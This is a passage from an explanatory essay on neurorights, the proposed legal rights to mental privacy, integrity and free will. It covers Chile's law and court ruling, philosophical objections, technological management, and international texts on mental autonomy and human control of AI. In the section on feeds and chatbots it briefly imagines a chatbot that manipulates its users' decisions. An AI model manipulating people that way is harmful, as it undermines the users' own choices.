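Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, described the unanimous ruling as the first of its kind in the world. The health institute evaluated the Insight and concluded in 2024 that it wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use. The device was therefore back in roughly the same position as before the judgment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that Chile still has no clear regulator for headbands like this one, or for the scores their software calculates.

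A separate bill was supposed to supply the detailed rules. The Senate passed it, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. That month a committee held hearings on the bill and scheduled a session to hear experts including Yuste, although Belisario and colleagues had thought the bill unlikely to be revived.

The delay may have given legislators time to fix a serious flaw. The bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover established treatments such as deep brain stimulation, and it requires explicit consent before any use, which a doctor can't obtain from someone who has just had a severe stroke. Critics also fear that patients who can't consent would lose access to brain-computer interfaces. These devices let some people communicate through their brain signals, so a law meant to protect people's control over their minds could take away a patient's only way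 of expressing a choice.

In July 2026 the Chamber approved a different bill in principle, with 128 votes in favour. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports that the bill regulates AI and recognises a "right to digital integrity".

### What the proposed rights would forbid

The Neurorights Foundation still lists five rights, though it now puts free will under the heading "agency". Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a different set in 2017: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

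Suppose Tomás drives a lorry, and his employer gives him a headband that measures how drowsy he is and can stimulate his brain with a weak current. The two lists would protect him in different ways:

| Right | Proposed by | What it would mean for Tomás |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Both | His employer may not pass his brain data to an insurer without his consent |
| Cognitive liberty | Ienca and Andorno | Nobody may force him to use the headband |
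| Mental integrity | Ienca and Andorno | Nobody may harm him by altering his brain signals without permission |
| Psychological continuity | Ienca and Andorno | Nobody may make him more obedient by stimulation he hasn't agreed to, even if he feels fine |
| Identity | Neurorights Foundation | The headband may not disrupt his sense of self |
| Free will, or agency | Neurorights Foundation | His employer may not secretly use the headband to steer his decisions |
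| Fair access to mental augmentation | Neurorights Foundation | Governments should set rules so that the benefits don't go only to some people |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | Neurorights Foundation | The software may not misjudge his drowsiness because of, say, his age or ethnicity |

The term "cognitive liberty" is older than either list. Writers in the early 2000s used it for a person's right to control their own consciousness, including their brain chemistry. The right therefore also includes the freedom to alter one's own mind, and a broad version would conflict with most countries' drug laws.

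Most of these rights depend on consent, which makes them weaker in the workplace. Tomás may agree to the headband because he can't afford to lose his job. Drawing on the Chilean scholar López, Belisario and colleagues add that even when consent is freely given, it is unclear what the law should do if someone agrees to a change in their brain and then suffers severe psychological harm.

### A right to something philosophers dispute

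The Foundation earlier defined the right to free will as "ultimate control" over one's own decisions, without unknown manipulation by external neurotechnologies. The German legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz objects to this wording in *Novel Neurorights* (2022), pointing out that philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone has ultimate control.

The philosopher Galen Strawson gives the best-known argument that nobody has ultimate control over their decisions. Suppose Tomás turns down an extra shift because he values evenings with his daughter. To be ultimately responsible for that decision, he would have to be responsible for having that value. He would need to have chosen it, for reasons he had also chosen, and so on without end. If Strawson is right, no law could give Tomás ultimate control, and a court that took the phrase literally would have to conclude that nobody has ever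 had it.

Bublitz concludes that the law should avoid rights to "eternally contested concepts". This seems too strict as a general rule. Courts protect freedom of religion without deciding whether any religion is true, and they can ask whether a bride consented freely without deciding whether the universe is deterministic. But in those cases they can look for a recognisable interference, such as a ban on worship or a threat from the bride's father, whereas with a bare right to free will they would not know which interference to look for.

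One defense of the right is that other rights already imply it, since people can't really exercise freedom of religion or expression without some ability to choose. *Free Will Under Siege*, a master's thesis (Gritsanova, 2023), considers this argument but leaves open whether free will also needs separate recognition. The argument is a good reason to care about people's ability to choose, but it gives a judge much less help in deciding what Tomás's employer may do.

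Bublitz finds a right against manipulation clearer, though he warns that it would need a theory of which influences are acceptable. Lawmakers could avoid part of that difficulty by naming the specific interference they want to prohibit. For example, a rule could bar companies from stimulating a person's nervous system to influence their decisions, or from using measurements of it to time or design an offer, unless the person has specifically agreed to that use.

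If the employer offered Tomás extra shifts whenever the headband showed that he was too tired to argue, the employer's records could prove a breach of this rule. Nobody would have to show that Tomás otherwise had ultimate control or that he suffered significant harm. The rule would make equal sense whether or not people believe in free will.

A precise rule will miss techniques nobody has thought of yet. Bublitz himself defends existing human rights by arguing that their abstract wording lets them cover cases their drafters never foresaw. The best arrangement is probably a general right against interference with a person's thinking, supported by statutes that forbid particular methods. Chile has something like the general right but has not yet passed such a statute.

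### Whether older rights are enough

The Foundation now says that neurorights are "not new human rights" and are either grounded in existing treaties or can come from further interpretation of them. This concedes much of what its critics argued. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects privacy and freedom of thought. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may restrict how people act on their beliefs but never freedom of thought itself.

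Bublitz worries that each new right devalues the others, and thinks anyone proposing one should first show where existing rights fail. He asks why the privacy of the mind should differ in principle from the privacy of the bedroom. If European data protection law leaves gaps, he would add brain data to its list of sensitive categories, alongside genetic and health data. Belisario and colleagues compare mind-reading with new weapons, which threaten life in new ways without changing what the right to life means.

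Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, reply that data protection law is poorly suited to brain data because it applies only to data that can identify someone, which recordings of brain activity usually can't. But a recording that is anonymous today may identify the person it came from once the technology improves or someone combines it with other data. They also argue that the law treats pieces of data in isolation and does too little to address what software infers from them. Amunátegui Perelló (2025), in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, likewise holds that neurotechnology makes neurorights necessary.

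Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare brain data with genetic data, which also reveal an unusual amount about a person. The comparison partly supports the other side because, as they note, lawyers treated genetic data as sensitive before European law named such data, and Chile's Supreme Court could have interpreted existing law to do the same for brain data.

On privacy, the critics seem to have the better argument, because an amended data protection law could fill the gaps that Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues describe. Freedom of thought is a harder case because courts have had few occasions to say what would violate it, so its absolute protection is largely untested. A clause that names the brain at least gives judges a reason to start testing that protection, as it did in Girardi's case, and it is harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

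### Feeds and chatbots

A social media feed can infer that someone is lonely from what they watch and how long they pause, without measuring their brain activity. Rights defined by the type of device used therefore mostly don't cover such inferences. For example, the Foundation's earlier version of the right to free will covered only manipulation by neurotechnologies, and Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity concerns interference with neural signals.

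The second part of Chile's clause protects information that comes from brain activity. A court is unlikely to read this literally enough to cover every message anyone has ever typed. Stanford Law School notes that it isn't clear how the law should treat even a score that Emotiv's software calculates from brain signals. A guess about someone's mood based on their scrolling is less clearly covered. The first part of the clause is more promising for protecting people from manipulation, because it requires technology in general to respect mental integrity. A Chilean court could apply it to a manipulative chatbot, though none seems to have done so.

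Leila's months of messages to a chatbot about her brother probably reveal far more about her than an hour with a headband would, yet only the headband data gets the special protection. Bublitz similarly asks what distinguishes brain data from a person's search history or movements.

The best answer is that Leila can choose not to type something, but she can't stop producing brain signals. That difference is real, but people can't fully control some other kinds of data either. Ines could hardly hide her tiredness from a shopping assistant that measured her typing speed. It would make more sense to protect any information that machines extract from people without their control, whether from brain signals or typing.

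Even that would deal mainly with prediction, and people can be steered without it. A feed that shows everyone the same misleading post can change people's decisions without using any data about them. Privacy rights won't stop this, so protection would have to come from a right against manipulation.

### Rules that nobody can break

Governments could try to protect people from all this by building the rules into the technology. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this technological management, which means designing products, places or processes so that people can't do the unwanted thing. Lucy (2024) argues in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* that a shift from law to this kind of control would reduce human agency in the world.

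Lucy's example is speeding. A legislature can set a limit, announce a penalty and try to catch offenders. Drivers then have to know the rule and decide whether to obey it. Or engineers can build cars that never exceed the local limit, so that drivers don't need to know the limit and have no choice about obeying it.

Under Lucy's fairly modest definition of agency, agents are aware of the world, deliberate about how to act in it, and have some control over what they do. Law depends on these abilities because it works by telling people what is expected of them, whereas a speed limiter works just as well on someone who has never heard of speed limits.

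Lucy admits the attraction of this kind of control. Cars that can't speed would prevent deaths and injuries, and save the cost of the resulting court cases. Walls and safes have also controlled people's behaviour for thousands of years. But Lucy worries about the scale of control that networked devices now allow, and that people may not notice it.

The claim about the total amount of agency is open to challenge. A pedestrian killed by a speeding driver has no agency left, so limiters might increase the total if they saved enough lives. Lucy's case is stronger for rules that are sometimes wrong. A driver taking a bleeding child to hospital can break the speed limit and explain herself afterwards, but not if a limiter prevents her car from going faster. Protesters have also helped to change unjust laws by openly breaking them, which they couldn't have done if disobedience had been impossible.

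Whose options the technology removes also matters. If Emotiv built a headband that couldn't upload recordings, the company would lose an option, but the wearer would gain control. Technological management can therefore protect people's choices when it restricts the company that would otherwise interfere with them.

Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in his 2020 lecture *Almost Human*, which examines how datafication affects human agency and the law. Datafication is the process of turning people and their behaviour into data that machines can act on. Uber's suspension of Karim illustrates the problem, because the data didn't include the closed road that explained his detour. A legal system that worked this way would respond to people's records without giving them a chance to answer.

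Law simplified people long before computers did, though. Lucy observes that law is full of abstractions, such as the "legal person", which tell us little about anyone in particular. People have some protection from these simplifications because they can argue that a category doesn't fit them. They can also sometimes get round technical control. Lucy warns against assuming that they can't, and refers to a book that Murray wrote with Chris Reed.

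### The international texts

Several international and American texts now address mental privacy, autonomy or human control. They differ greatly in legal force:

| Text | What it protects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology (2025) | Mental privacy and freedom of thought, among other things | Not binding, but member states are expected to report on what they have done |
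| Article 7 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Binding on countries that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Neural-data laws in Colorado and California (2024) | Data from measuring the brain and nerves | Binding on companies that the states' privacy laws cover |
| British proposal (November 2026) | Human control of AI | None unless countries agree on a text, and then dependent on its form |

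UNESCO's recommendation warns against non-therapeutic uses of neurotechnology on children and against using it to monitor workers' productivity. It also covers other data, such as eye movements, when companies use them to infer mental states. This makes it more relevant to feeds and chatbots than most neurorights are, but it isn't legally binding, so Tomás couldn't sue his employer for ignoring it.

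The autonomy clause in the Council of Europe's convention can apply to any AI system, because the convention doesn't mention brains. Countries must adopt or maintain measures that respect autonomy, but they can largely decide what those measures are and how they apply to private companies. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Once in force, it would place duties on governments, and a user couldn't sue a chatbot's owner based on the clause alone.

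The American laws are narrower but easier to enforce. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before they use neural data, while California lets people limit how companies use it. Montana and Connecticut have since passed their own laws. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's law expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a feed's inference about someone's mood wouldn't count as neural data. Other parts of California's privacy law may still cover that inference as ordinary personal data.

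The British proposal is the newest and the least defined. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Keeping AI under human control would not necessarily protect each person's choices, because a company whose managers fully controlled a feed could satisfy the principle even if its users had no idea how the feed was influencing them.
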